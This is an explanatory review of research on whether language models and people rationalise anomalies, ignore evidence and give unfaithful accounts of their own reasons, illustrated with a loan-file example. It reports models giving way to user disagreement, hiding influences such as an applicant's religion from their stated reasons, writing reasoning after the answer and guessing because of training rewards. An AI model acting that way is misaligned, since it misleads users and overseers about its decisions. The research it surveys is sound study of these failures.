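| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a belief after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

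Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* makes clear that the 68% counts runs in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. A long run may contain dozens of results, so the figure sounds worse than it is. The ignored evidence also need not contradict anything. In one example, Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the right one, mentioned the list, and then went on guessing structures one at a time. The rate was highest in procedural tasks (82%), where an unused result may do no harm, and lowest in tasks that depend on testing hypotheses (60%).

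The 26% is a share of all runs, including those in which no evidence contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so it does not mean that the agents refused to change their minds in the other 74%. The unresolved contradictions are more informative. Sonnet 4.5 left a contradiction unresolved in 23% of its runs but revised a belief in 41%, and some runs may have contained both.

In most of the cases Ríos-García and colleagues found, the agent collected a result and never used it, so it gave no reason for setting the result aside. Most of the unchanged answers in Zhang and Li's study also came with no reason for setting the contrary evidence aside.

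Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better software around a model will not solve the problem. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success, and the choice between two ways of connecting the model to its tools for 1.5%. In the hypothesis-testing tasks, giving agents the opening steps of earlier successful runs helped only when those steps included almost the entire solution. But both ways of connecting the tools were fairly basic, and neither made the agent keep track of what it believed.

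### Making agents record their beliefs

Several groups have since built software that does this. One example is the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, described in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026). The agent registers each hypothesis with an estimated probability that it is true, and can change the estimate only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below.

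The protocol was tried with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a simulation favours. In one run, the agent using the protocol gave a textbook-style explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing it. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison is a little unfair, because the planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs and may have updated them without recording the change. It also rests on only three runs of each agent.

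More worryingly, the agent never overturned a hypothesis with a starting probability above 0.7. It may have been confident only when it was right, or it may have tested the hypotheses it favoured too gently. It also judged the quality of its own evidence. A model that began 90% sure of a bonus could follow the same protocol and produce a neat record of evidence for it.

*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the failure to revise more directly. Its agents, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, used simulated experiments to discover altered laws of physics. In 15.7% of 243 runs, an ordinary agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise it. With EpiCompass, a system that records which results support or contradict each hypothesis and shows the agent the whole record before it submits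 an answer, that rate fell to 9.5%. The rate of claims that the agent's own data did not support also fell, from 25.1% to 19.8%.

The agents also found the correct law more often, 61% of the time instead of 47%. The belief records account for only part of this improvement. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points when the researchers removed the belief updates, by another 3 when they also removed the final review, and by a further 7 when they also removed a step in which the agent compares four candidate hypotheses.

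*EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the agent record its predictions before every experiment. The agent maintains several competing causal models, each a set of equations for how some quantities affect others, and records what each one predicts. After the experiment, it revises the models that were wrong and rejects any revision that no longer fits the earlier results. Zhao and colleagues argue that recording predictions first prevents the agent from rationalising the outcome afterwards.

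With GPT-5.5, the success rate for discovering an unfamiliar physical law in a single attempt rose from 7% to 56%. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent recovered the complete network of influences among a set of genes 77% of the time, up from 19%.

This benefit disappeared when Zhao and colleagues replaced the equations with hypotheses written in ordinary language. The score for explaining the physical laws fell from 75% to 48%, slightly below the 52% that an agent scored without the system. Choosing experiments at random also lowered the score, to 47%. The gains seem to have depended on predictions precise enough to be proved wrong and on experiments that could distinguish between the competing models.

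All of these experiments took place in simulations, where an agent can order another test whenever its budget allows. A lender has fewer tests available, but before anyone opens the payslip, the lender can still ask the model what it should show if the 48,000 is genuine and what it should show if that figure has an extra zero.

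## Do people and models rationalise alike, and for the same reasons?

A data scientist who accepts a false spike at age 38 and a model that attributes an extra zero to a bonus may write similar sentences for different reasons. The person may be short of time or afraid of looking foolish, while the model may be producing the kind of reply its training rewarded. If so, a remedy that works for one may not work for the other. Researchers can investigate how similar people and models are by giving them the same test, then changing one suspected cause at a time.

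### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers have tested both people and language models for choice blindness, which means failing to notice that one's choice has been swapped, often while giving reasons for the option one didn't choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated it with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons behind the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a hidden second card to hand over the rejected face instead.

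People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every other sign of detection, including remarks in a later interview, raised the total to 26% at most. People noticed more swaps when they chose at their own pace than when they had only two or five seconds, but they did no better when the faces looked quite different from each other.

Independent raters found the reasons for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones. Many of the reasons would have suited either face. Some fit only the swapped-in face, as when a person said they had liked the woman's dark hair after picking a blonde. Others fit only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled.

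The wrong photograph is a kind of anomaly, because it does not fit what the person had just done. But most people showed no sign of noticing it, so they were not rationalising in the full sense when they gave an unsupported reason.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) ran the test with text instead of faces. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers, the sort of judgement that developers collect to train models. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer, labelled as the worker's choice, and asked the worker to justify choosing it. The workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected.

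| What the justification drew on | Justifications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Content of the answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Content of the swapped answer | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications based on the swapped answer clearly defend a choice that the worker never made. One worker had chosen an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer called Lucifer itself a planet, and the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The 69 justifications that matched the original answer suggest that those workers remembered their reasons and may hardly have read the new text. A comment such as "Good response. I like it" shows little except that the worker was willing to write something.

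The 91% figure is therefore better evidence that workers didn't object than that they invented reasons. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker wrote that the answer was not theirs. Nine workers didn't object to any swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have noticed at the time and said nothing, or worked it out later. Many workers may also have had no firm preference to remember, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and chance would give 50%.

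### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu put fifteen models through a similar test. Each model compared 200 pairs of answers and justified its choices. The next message said it had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

When a model accepted a false account, its response could look very human. In a pilot run, DeepSeek-V3 first dismissed one answer as "unhelpful and repetitive". After receiving the false message, it praised the same answer as "focused, clear, and relevant". Such lapses were rare in that run, where DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of the 100 false accounts.

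Most models did far better than the 50 workers, but they had an easier task. A model could reread its first answer in the conversation, while the workers had only their memories and a page that showed them the wrong text.

To find out what the models relied on to detect the swap, Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false account 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, even though the conversation still contained the label of its first choice, which contradicted that account. Wu concludes that models detect the swap by shallow text matching, not by monitoring themselves. That may be true of DeepSeek-R1, but acceptance rose significantly in only four of the fifteen models, and six caught nearly every false account with or without their earlier reasons.

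It is hard to design a version of the swap test that would be equally difficult for people and models. If researchers deleted the first answer from the conversation, the model would have no record of its choice, and nobody could expect it to notice the swap. A person's memory of a choice usually fades but does not disappear.

### Explaining an odd photograph

Choice blindness concerns reasons for one's own behaviour, but Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues (2025) compared how people and a model explain odd things in the world in *CAVE*. They collected 361 photographs and screenshots from online forums, most of which contained something out of place, such as an object in the wrong position or a sign with a contradictory message.

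For 100 of these oddities, they told GPT-4o what was odd and why, then asked for a realistic account of how it had happened. Three judges compared each account with one written by a person on plausibility, relevance to the picture and creativity. On each measure, an average of fewer than seven of GPT-4o's accounts beat the human one. Many were similar in quality, especially where GPT-4o had found the oddity by itself in an earlier test.

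GPT-4o's explanations tended to involve forgetfulness, an accident or a faulty machine. People's explanations were more imaginative but sometimes less plausible. In the loan file example, the extra zero is closer to the kind of explanation GPT-4o gave, and the inheritance is closer to the kind people gave.

One might expect the opposite result from a model that explains errors away, but neither GPT-4o nor the people were rationalising here. The researchers had already told the model that something was odd and asked it for a guess. The comparison was also demanding for GPT-4o, because expert annotators had checked and refined the human accounts.

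GPT-4o was much worse at spotting oddities than at explaining them. It scored 51% at finding them, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. When told what the oddity was, it correctly explained why it was odd 88% of the time. Much like the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, it often had the knowledge it needed but did not apply it until someone pointed out the problem.

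### The nearest thing to the data scientists' test

No published study appears to have given language models the task that Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists, in which false 38-year-olds were hidden in census data and the questions didn't mention a fault. *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises* (2023) comes close. In that study, language models picked out surprising patterns in simple predictive models, then suggested reasons for them and proposed repairs. Offering reasons at that point is harmless because the language model has already pointed out the oddity.

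*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, which appeared in November 2026, reports a stricter test. Researchers planted a flaw in each of 24 models that predict patient outcomes, in some cases by reversing the effect of a risk factor. A language model had to find the flaws only by querying the prediction models and studying the results. It audited each one three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%), listing it first in 68 of them. All three misses involved the prediction model with the smallest reversed effect. Because the three runs on each model either all found the flaw or all missed it, the result rests on 24 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%.

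The data scientists earned credit in only 25% of their attempts on faults in the data. But the language model's only task was to look for problems, whereas the data scientists were answering questions about charts. A conventional script that checked for known risk factors also found all 24 flaws, so the test may have been fairly easy for anything looking for flaws. A fair comparison would give a model the same charts and questions as the data scientists and record whether it flagged the spike at 38, did not mention it or invented a reason for it.

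### What people and models already believe

Prior knowledge is the best-supported cause of rationalisation that people and models share. Students who expected wealth to bring happiness were more likely to find that link in a chart with conflicting trends. Agents followed reversed evidence far more often when researchers replaced gene names with codes.

Yet people and models can respond differently when data conflict with prior expectations. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, some people who saw charts with scrambled labels decided that the charts made sense. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a similar test on models. Researchers altered tables of SHAP values, the kind of numbers behind some of the data scientists' charts, and had models turn each table into a short narrative. For tables about students' grades, the narratives departed from the altered data most often on the number of classes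 a student had failed before, where it would be hardest to explain why more failures should help. The models tended to describe the effect in the direction that makes sense instead of the direction shown in the table.

The people in the survey changed their story to fit the strange chart, whereas the models misreported the table and kept the familiar story. This error resembles the reports of ordinary trends in Couch and Altman's altered car data. It is not rationalising, because the models never report the odd value, but as with rationalising, the reader does not learn that anything looks wrong.

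The researchers suggest that the models were correcting statements that seemed unreasonable. Their counts fit that explanation but don't show whether the models registered the strange values before replacing them.

### How explaining can hide an exception

*The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) studied people learning to sort examples into categories. The examples were man-made objects in one experiment and people in the other. Prompting learners to explain what they see often helps them, because it leads them to look for a broad pattern. But when the pattern had exceptions, explaining made learning worse, because learners applied the pattern too broadly and neglected the cases that broke it.

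Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) adapted this task for models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*. A tempting rule sorted most of the examples correctly but failed on a few. The models needed more rounds of practice to learn the right labels when they reasoned step by step than when they answered directly.

A lender who asks a model to explain how pay varies with occupation is asking for a broad pattern, so the model may overlook an exception, such as one applicant whose pay has an extra zero. o3 similarly described a series of numbers as rising by eight each time, although the last step was seven.

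However, Liu and colleagues also found tasks on which deliberate thinking makes people worse but does not harm models. In Mai and colleagues' stories about ambiguous events, step-by-step reasoning brought models closer to human judgement. The effect of reasoning therefore depends on the task, and psychologists' findings about people are only a rough guide to where it will harm models. These results also don't show that a model overlooks exceptions because it is searching for broad patterns, as people seem to do. A model predicts its next words from the text so far, including any rule it has written down, and that alone might make it stick to a wrong rule.

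### Attachment to an earlier answer

People tend to stand by their earlier decisions, which is called choice-supportive bias. In one experiment, people judged the general direction in which a field of dots was moving, then estimated the exact direction, and their first judgement biased their estimates.

Models can show it too. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. In some trials, they hid the model's first answer by replacing it with "xx".

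| Condition | Changed its answer, first answer visible | Changed its answer, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| All advice combined | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Adviser disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| First answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

The last row is the most informative because the bias disappeared when the researchers told the model that the answer came from elsewhere, even though they displayed the same kind of answer. Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the model was simply copying. They asked it an easy question, which of two numbers was even, and displayed a wrong answer as its own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it was not copying blindly.

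Kumaran and colleagues suggest that people and models both give up some accuracy for the sake of consistency. That describes the behaviour well, but the causes could differ. According to some theories, people stick to a choice because it saves mental effort or avoids regret, but the experiments on Gemma tested neither explanation. The model might instead have learned from human writing that people usually stand by what they have said.

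In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, then asked for its true opinion of him and told it not to rely on the essay. Its ratings moved strongly towards the view it had just argued.

In people, such shifts depend heavily on choice. Someone who freely agrees to argue against their own view often moves towards the new position, but someone ordered to do so usually doesn't. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's beliefs. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study of 900 conversations. In some, they ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay. In others, they said it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them.

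The gap between ratings after praise and ratings after criticism was larger with the appearance of choice (2.32 standard deviations) than without it (1.76). Lehr and colleagues take this difference as evidence of something that works like a human sense of self. But about three-quarters of the gap remained without a choice, a condition in which people barely change their minds, so most of the effect does not follow the human pattern.

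Cummins and colleagues replied in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can drastically change a model's answers, so the result can be explained without assuming the model has a sense of self. They also found that a favourable or hostile essay swayed GPT-4o's ratings regardless of who had written it. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), answered that they had claimed only mimicry, not sentience, and presented new data that they say refute the objection.

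Both sides can be partly right. The text of an essay seems to sway the model regardless of who wrote it, and Gemma's results show that authorship can matter too, at least for another model on another task. Neither finding requires the model to have a self, since phrases such as "your original answer" and "freely choose" are part of the prompt, and a model can respond to them as it does to any other words.

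The bias matters to the lender whatever its cause. If a model has already attributed the 48,000 to a bonus, it may later, in the same conversation, be bad at assessing whether the figure is an error.

### Guessing and giving way

Models may also invent reasons because developers have rewarded guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can only gain points, so a model trained to do well on such tests learns to guess, like a student in an exam that doesn't penalise mistakes.

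They propose deducting points for errors. Suppose a model should answer only when it is more than t sure of being right. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, then a guess with probability p of being right earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs three points. The story about the applicant's bonus had about a 6% chance of being true. Under the usual scoring it earns 0.06 points on average, slightly more than "I don't know". With the penalty it earns 0.06 − 0.94 × 3 = −2.76 points, and the model does better to admit that it can't tell.

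OpenAI's results with missing images support this argument only indirectly. Answers about missing images became much rarer after OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that a task was impossible, but the test did not measure how models explain odd values.

People respond to incentives too, but usually to those they face at the time. A student who guesses in an exam may say "I don't know" to a friend an hour later. A model's habit of guessing comes from rewards it received during training, and it may persist when the model reviews a loan file, where a wrong guess is expensive.

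Compliance is another possible cause. In a separate condition, Wu correctly stated each model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. Across the thirteen models with valid results, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Many of the same models had firmly corrected the false account of their choice, so they gave way because someone disagreed, not because they had lost track of what they had chosen.

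Giving way is not always a mistake, because a user's opinion is some evidence about which answer is more useful. The question is how much weight it deserves, and Kumaran and colleagues could measure this because they told Gemma how accurate its adviser was. Suppose a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

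(0.75 × 0.30) / (0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 0.56.

When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have after such disagreement. In this example, a fall of that size would leave it only about 27% sure. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by roughly the right amount. So a lender who says the 48,000 is surely a bonus could easily persuade a model to drop a correct warning.

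People in choice blindness experiments may sometimes comply too. Wu cites measurements of pupil size which suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it. They might stay silent because they trust the experimenter or don't want to make a fuss. Their silence would resemble the models' compliance, but nobody has shown that a model complies to avoid awkwardness.

### Motives known only in people

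Much human rationalising seems to protect people's image of themselves as competent and decent, or the position of a group they belong to. No experiment described so far shows either motive in a model.

Motivated reasoning can mean reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of group loyalty. They repeated four studies of people, giving ten models the same materials and comparing how support for each policy varied across conditions. In one of the original studies, people read about a US energy law, and those warned that they would have to justify their party affiliation moved closer to their party's position.

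The comparison used a correlation that equals 1 when people and a model rank the conditions in the same order, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The results ranged from −0.26 to 0.53, and none showed a close match. This is only weak evidence that models lack motives such as loyalty, because the main experiments gave them no party to be loyal to and most of the models were small or fairly old.

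Missing answers also make the comparison harder to interpret. Pate and colleagues dropped a model from a study if it gave too few usable answers in any condition, which removed 18 of the 40 possible comparisons. Mai and colleagues also excluded noncommittal replies. Excluding these replies simplifies the statistics, but declining to commit is often the right response to an anomaly. A study that discards such replies cannot show whether people or models more readily say that the data don't settle the question.

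*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) notes that models often show larger effects than people do, and sometimes show effects where people showed none. GPT-4o's opinions about Putin also shifted far more than opinions did in human studies. Even a close match would not establish a shared motive. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that models cannot reproduce human responses in situations too far from their training text. If so, a model might behave like a person in a famous experiment partly because it has read descriptions of that experiment. Variations that nobody has written about would be better tests.

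In Kaur and colleagues' study, people who had interpretability charts answered the later questions in a few minutes, possibly because a good-enough answer spared them further effort. A model may also stop at the first plausible answer, but there is no evidence that it does so because it is tired or finds further checking unpleasant. Lehr and colleagues accept that a language model cannot feel the discomfort that usually accompanies cognitive dissonance in people.

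### Is "confabulation" the right word?

Confabulation is a sincere but unfounded account of one's own reasons or memories. Psychiatrists use the word for accounts given by some patients with brain damage. When asked about an event they attended, someone with amnesia may describe it in convincing detail instead of saying that they can't remember. Patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate sometimes explain an action that one hemisphere started, even though the hemisphere that controls speech has no access to the reasons for it.

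Some writers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination" for a model's inventions. A hallucination is a false perception, whereas a model that lacks a fact fills the gap with something plausible, as a patient with amnesia does. "Confabulation" also doesn't imply that the model is lying. Johansson and colleagues use the word for people who gave reasons for choosing faces they had not chosen, and Wu uses it for both the workers and DeepSeek-V3, which gave much the same kind of answer.

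The main objection is that sincerity implies belief. A patient who confabulates believes the story, but it is unclear whether a model believes anything it writes. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* compares inference to scientific work, in which people think of a hypothesis and then test it. It argues that models by themselves do only the first part, because they predict which words are likely to follow and do not evaluate whether the result is true. On that view, a model's story about a bonus is neither sincere nor insincere.

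"Rationalise" may also be too kind a word in some cases. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that models had often expressed doubt in their reasoning before writing in support of a false claim. An answer that leaves out a doubt the model has just written down doesn't much resemble an honest mistake, whether or not models have beliefs.

Johansson and colleagues found so little difference between the reasons people gave for real and swapped choices that they raised the possibility that confabulation is the norm in people, and that truthful reports are what need explaining. This weakens another objection, that confabulation suggests a breakdown, while a model produces its true and false statements by the same process.

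The word is reasonable for a model's account of its own choices, as long as it describes only the output and not the model's beliefs. It fits the loan file less well, because an invented bonus is a claim about the applicant, not about the model's reasons or memories, and the lender can check it against a payslip.

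## Do a model's stated reasons show what drove its decision?

No outside record can confirm a model's explanation of its own decision in the way a payslip can confirm an income. Suppose a model refuses the applicant whose file lists an income of 48,000 and writes that the applicant has too much debt. The debt may have led to the refusal, but it may also be just a respectable reason to give for a refusal based on the strange income.

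The lender can again test this by editing the file. If the model still refuses when the debt is halved but approves when the income is lowered to 4,800, the income probably decided the case. The approval would be especially strong evidence, because the same debt is harder to repay on a smaller income.

Even repeated reruns can mislead, because if the debt and the income are each enough to cause a refusal, correcting only one of them won't change the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that asking for an explanation may itself influence the decision, so the lender should word the request the same way every time.

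### One sentence about religion

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They made two versions of each application that differed in one feature, such as a sentence about the applicant's religion. They then looked for features that changed a model's decisions but rarely appeared among its stated reasons.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When it reached different decisions on two versions of an application, it cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In one pair, it cited the debt-to-income ratio as a reason to refuse one version, but called the same ratio acceptable in the other given the applicant's creditworthiness. A lender who saw only one of these responses would probably find it sensible.

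A single pair is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the model answered each version only once, and some of its decisions might have changed on a second run of the same version. The evidence that religion mattered is that more decisions changed in one direction than in the other.

The researchers found similar effects when models chose job candidates to interview from 1,336 résumés. Gemma 3 27B favoured women by 5 points, and QwQ-32B favoured candidates with better Spanish by 4 points. But models often disclosed what influenced them. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, when a feature did not qualify as a hidden influence, it was usually because the model had cited it.

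### The attribute that mattered most

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) measured how often a model's stated reason matches the factor that best accounts for its choices. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, such as a drug's efficacy and safety, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all four. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most to its choice.

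For each model and topic, Freedman and Toni fitted a logistic regression to the choices on 400 problems. This is a formula that gives each attribute a weight:

log-odds of choosing A = constant + the sum of (weight × A's lead over B) for all four attributes.

They used the formula to predict choices on 100 new problems. The attribute that contributed most to the predicted choice counted as its driver.

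Suppose a model compares two loan applicants, and the fitted weights are 0.8 for income and 1.5 for debt. Applicant A is two levels better on income and one level better on debt. Income contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and debt contributes 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so income is the driver by a margin of 0.1.

The regression predicted 80.4% of the choices. The stated attribute matched the driver 61.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from naming one of the four attributes at random. The table averages the results over the three topics and lists them first without reasoning, then with it.

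| Model | Regression predicted the choice | Stated attribute matched the driver |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87% → 86% | 70% → 78% |
| GPT-5-nano | 83% → 80% | 48% → 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | 83% → 82% | 60% → 69% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 77% → 65% | 56% → 44% |

Three of the models gave better reports when they reasoned first. Ministral gave worse ones, but its reasoning setting used a different version of the model, and the regression predicted that version's choices poorly.

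The 61% probably understates how accurately the models explained their choices. When the regression predicts the wrong choice, its driver favours the option the model rejected, so it is unlikely to match the model's stated reason. Without those cases, agreement could be as high as 76% (0.610 / 0.804). In many of the remaining mismatches, the top two attributes were nearly tied, like the loan applicants' 1.6 and 1.5. Stated reasons differed from the driver in 42% of cases with the narrowest gaps between the top two, but in only 11% of cases with the widest.

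The models also rarely named an absurd attribute. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label, the models named the replacement in at most 0.3% of cases.

For three combinations of model and topic, they also removed attributes to see which ones mattered. Across 314 cases in which the model's stated attribute differed from the driver identified by the regression, removing the driver changed the choice 59% of the time, compared with 36% for the stated attribute. So the regression identified the more influential attribute more often than the model did.

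Some of the choices counted in the 36% would have changed anyway, so the figure doesn't show that the stated attribute mattered in a third of these cases. In the main experiment, two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time when only the order of the text or the random sampling varied.

### Stated and measured influence in financial data

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*. They used SHAP, the tool from Kaur and colleagues' study that estimates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction.

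Four small open models predicted whether companies would go bankrupt, borrowers would repay loans, and finance workers would lose their licences. The researchers asked each model whether each input would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared its answers with the SHAP results. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Asking for a brief explanation as well raised each model's average by 2 to 8 percentage points. On the loan data, the best model, Gemma 2 9B, matched SHAP on 8 of 12 inputs.

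AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the names of the inputs. A word such as "profit" sounds positive whatever its effect on the model's predictions. Nisbett and Wilson give a similar account of how people explain their own judgements.

But the comparison is a weak test of how models explain particular decisions. The models were asked about each input in general, without being shown an application or decision. The phrase "positive impact on the classification task" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that an input raises the predicted probability or that it improves the prediction. And the models' predictions were only slightly better than chance, so the models may have had little consistent behaviour to describe.

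### Supplying the missing fact

Models often justify rejecting an option by naming something it lacks. If a model refuses a loan and gives the lack of a payslip in the file as its reason, the lender can add one and ask again.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with six open models. The candidates were possible answers to quiz questions, such as films or people, each with a short profile. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide which of two films had the director who died later. It chose *Nootrukku Nooru* and ruled out another film "because the profile does not mention the director's death".

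Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death to the rejected film's profile, and the model switched to that film. The sentence was untrue, but the test required only that the profile include a date. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, the model kept its original choice.

Most cases were less clear. In about 380 cases with three of the models and four options, the missing fact changed the model's decision when the irrelevant sentence did not in 25 cases, and the reverse happened in 7. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about 5% of cases. Rastogi found no significant difference with the other three models. With the original three models and six options, the counts were 32 and 15, and the difference was not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

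In Rastogi's tests with six options, adding the irrelevant sentence to a rejected option made the model switch to that option more often when the model had named it than when it had not. Almost any edit to a close rival may therefore change the model's choice, so a lender who adds a payslip should also try adding an irrelevant document.

A low rate of switching doesn't show that the stated reasons were false. Rastogi excluded cases in which the rejected option was the right answer, so a model that could identify the right answer should not have switched. A pilot study gives clearer evidence of bad reasons. In about 32% of the specific rejections, the stated reason was that a profile lacked a fact it contained.

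The pilot also suggests that many reasons appear only because someone asks for them. The models named a missing fact in 21% of cases without being asked and in 73% when asked, while their accuracy stayed at about 68%.

### Explaining a secret choice

These tests compare a model's decisions on different files, so they cannot show whether a reason existed before the model wrote it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, addressed this with a guessing game that gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and the instruction "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE."

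Shkolnikov's software wrote the "DONE" itself, so the text was identical in every game. A model's internal state depends entirely on the text it has processed, so the state was identical too. But when asked later which option it had chosen, the model gave answers spread across all ten. No game could have contained a hidden choice of option 7, because the games that ended with other answers had started from the same state.

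Both models reported a secret choice consistently when it was already in the conversation. If the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, they gave option 8 about 99.9% of the probability when asked for it later. Shkolnikov also used the random sampling to pick an option and added it to the conversation. The models then kept to that option about 99% of the time, and their explanations matched it too.

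Two games with the same history could therefore end with the model explaining why it chose option 3 in one and option 7 in the other. The games were identical until the sampling picked an option, so neither explanation could describe an earlier reason for that particular choice. Some models in Wu's study likewise defended choices they had not made.

The experiment is limited evidence about explanations. Shkolnikov mainly checked which option an explanation named, and did not test the quality of the reasons. Choosing among ten numbers also requires no reason, whereas a loan file contains evidence. After reading the file, a model may already lean strongly towards refusing the loan for a reason that it later reports correctly.

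### The same answer to opposite questions

A model may also lean towards an answer for a poor reason and then write an argument to support it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for this using 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Each model had to reason step by step before answering yes or no.

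One pair of questions compared the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no and gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered no, this time incorrectly, on the grounds that the comparison is not meaningful for places so far apart. It answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 runs and to the second in 126.

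The researchers counted a pair's answers as contradictory only if the model was right far more often on one version than on the other, and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory answers to 13.5% of pairs, compared with 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning.

Sometimes the models changed the facts instead of the argument, for example by giving different release dates for the same film. The researchers accept that a question's wording may change which facts a model recalls, in which case those facts would lead to the answer. However, they could partly detect a model's lean towards yes or no from its internal activity before it began to reason, which suggests that at least some of the arguments came after the answer.

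### Disowning an answer

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether changing Claude models' internal activity before an answer affects how they describe that answer. The change would have no effect if the models only ever reread the conversation and made up a reason.

Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but forced it to reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity associated with "bread" to the model's processing before its reply. The model now often said it had meant the word and invented a reason why it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, it then said its explanation was odd and backed away from it.

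Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model's claim that it had meant to say "bread" therefore depended on its earlier internal activity. This counts against Sarkar's view that a model has no access to the computation behind an earlier answer. But the model also invented a reason in this test, since the word was there only because Lindsey had inserted it.

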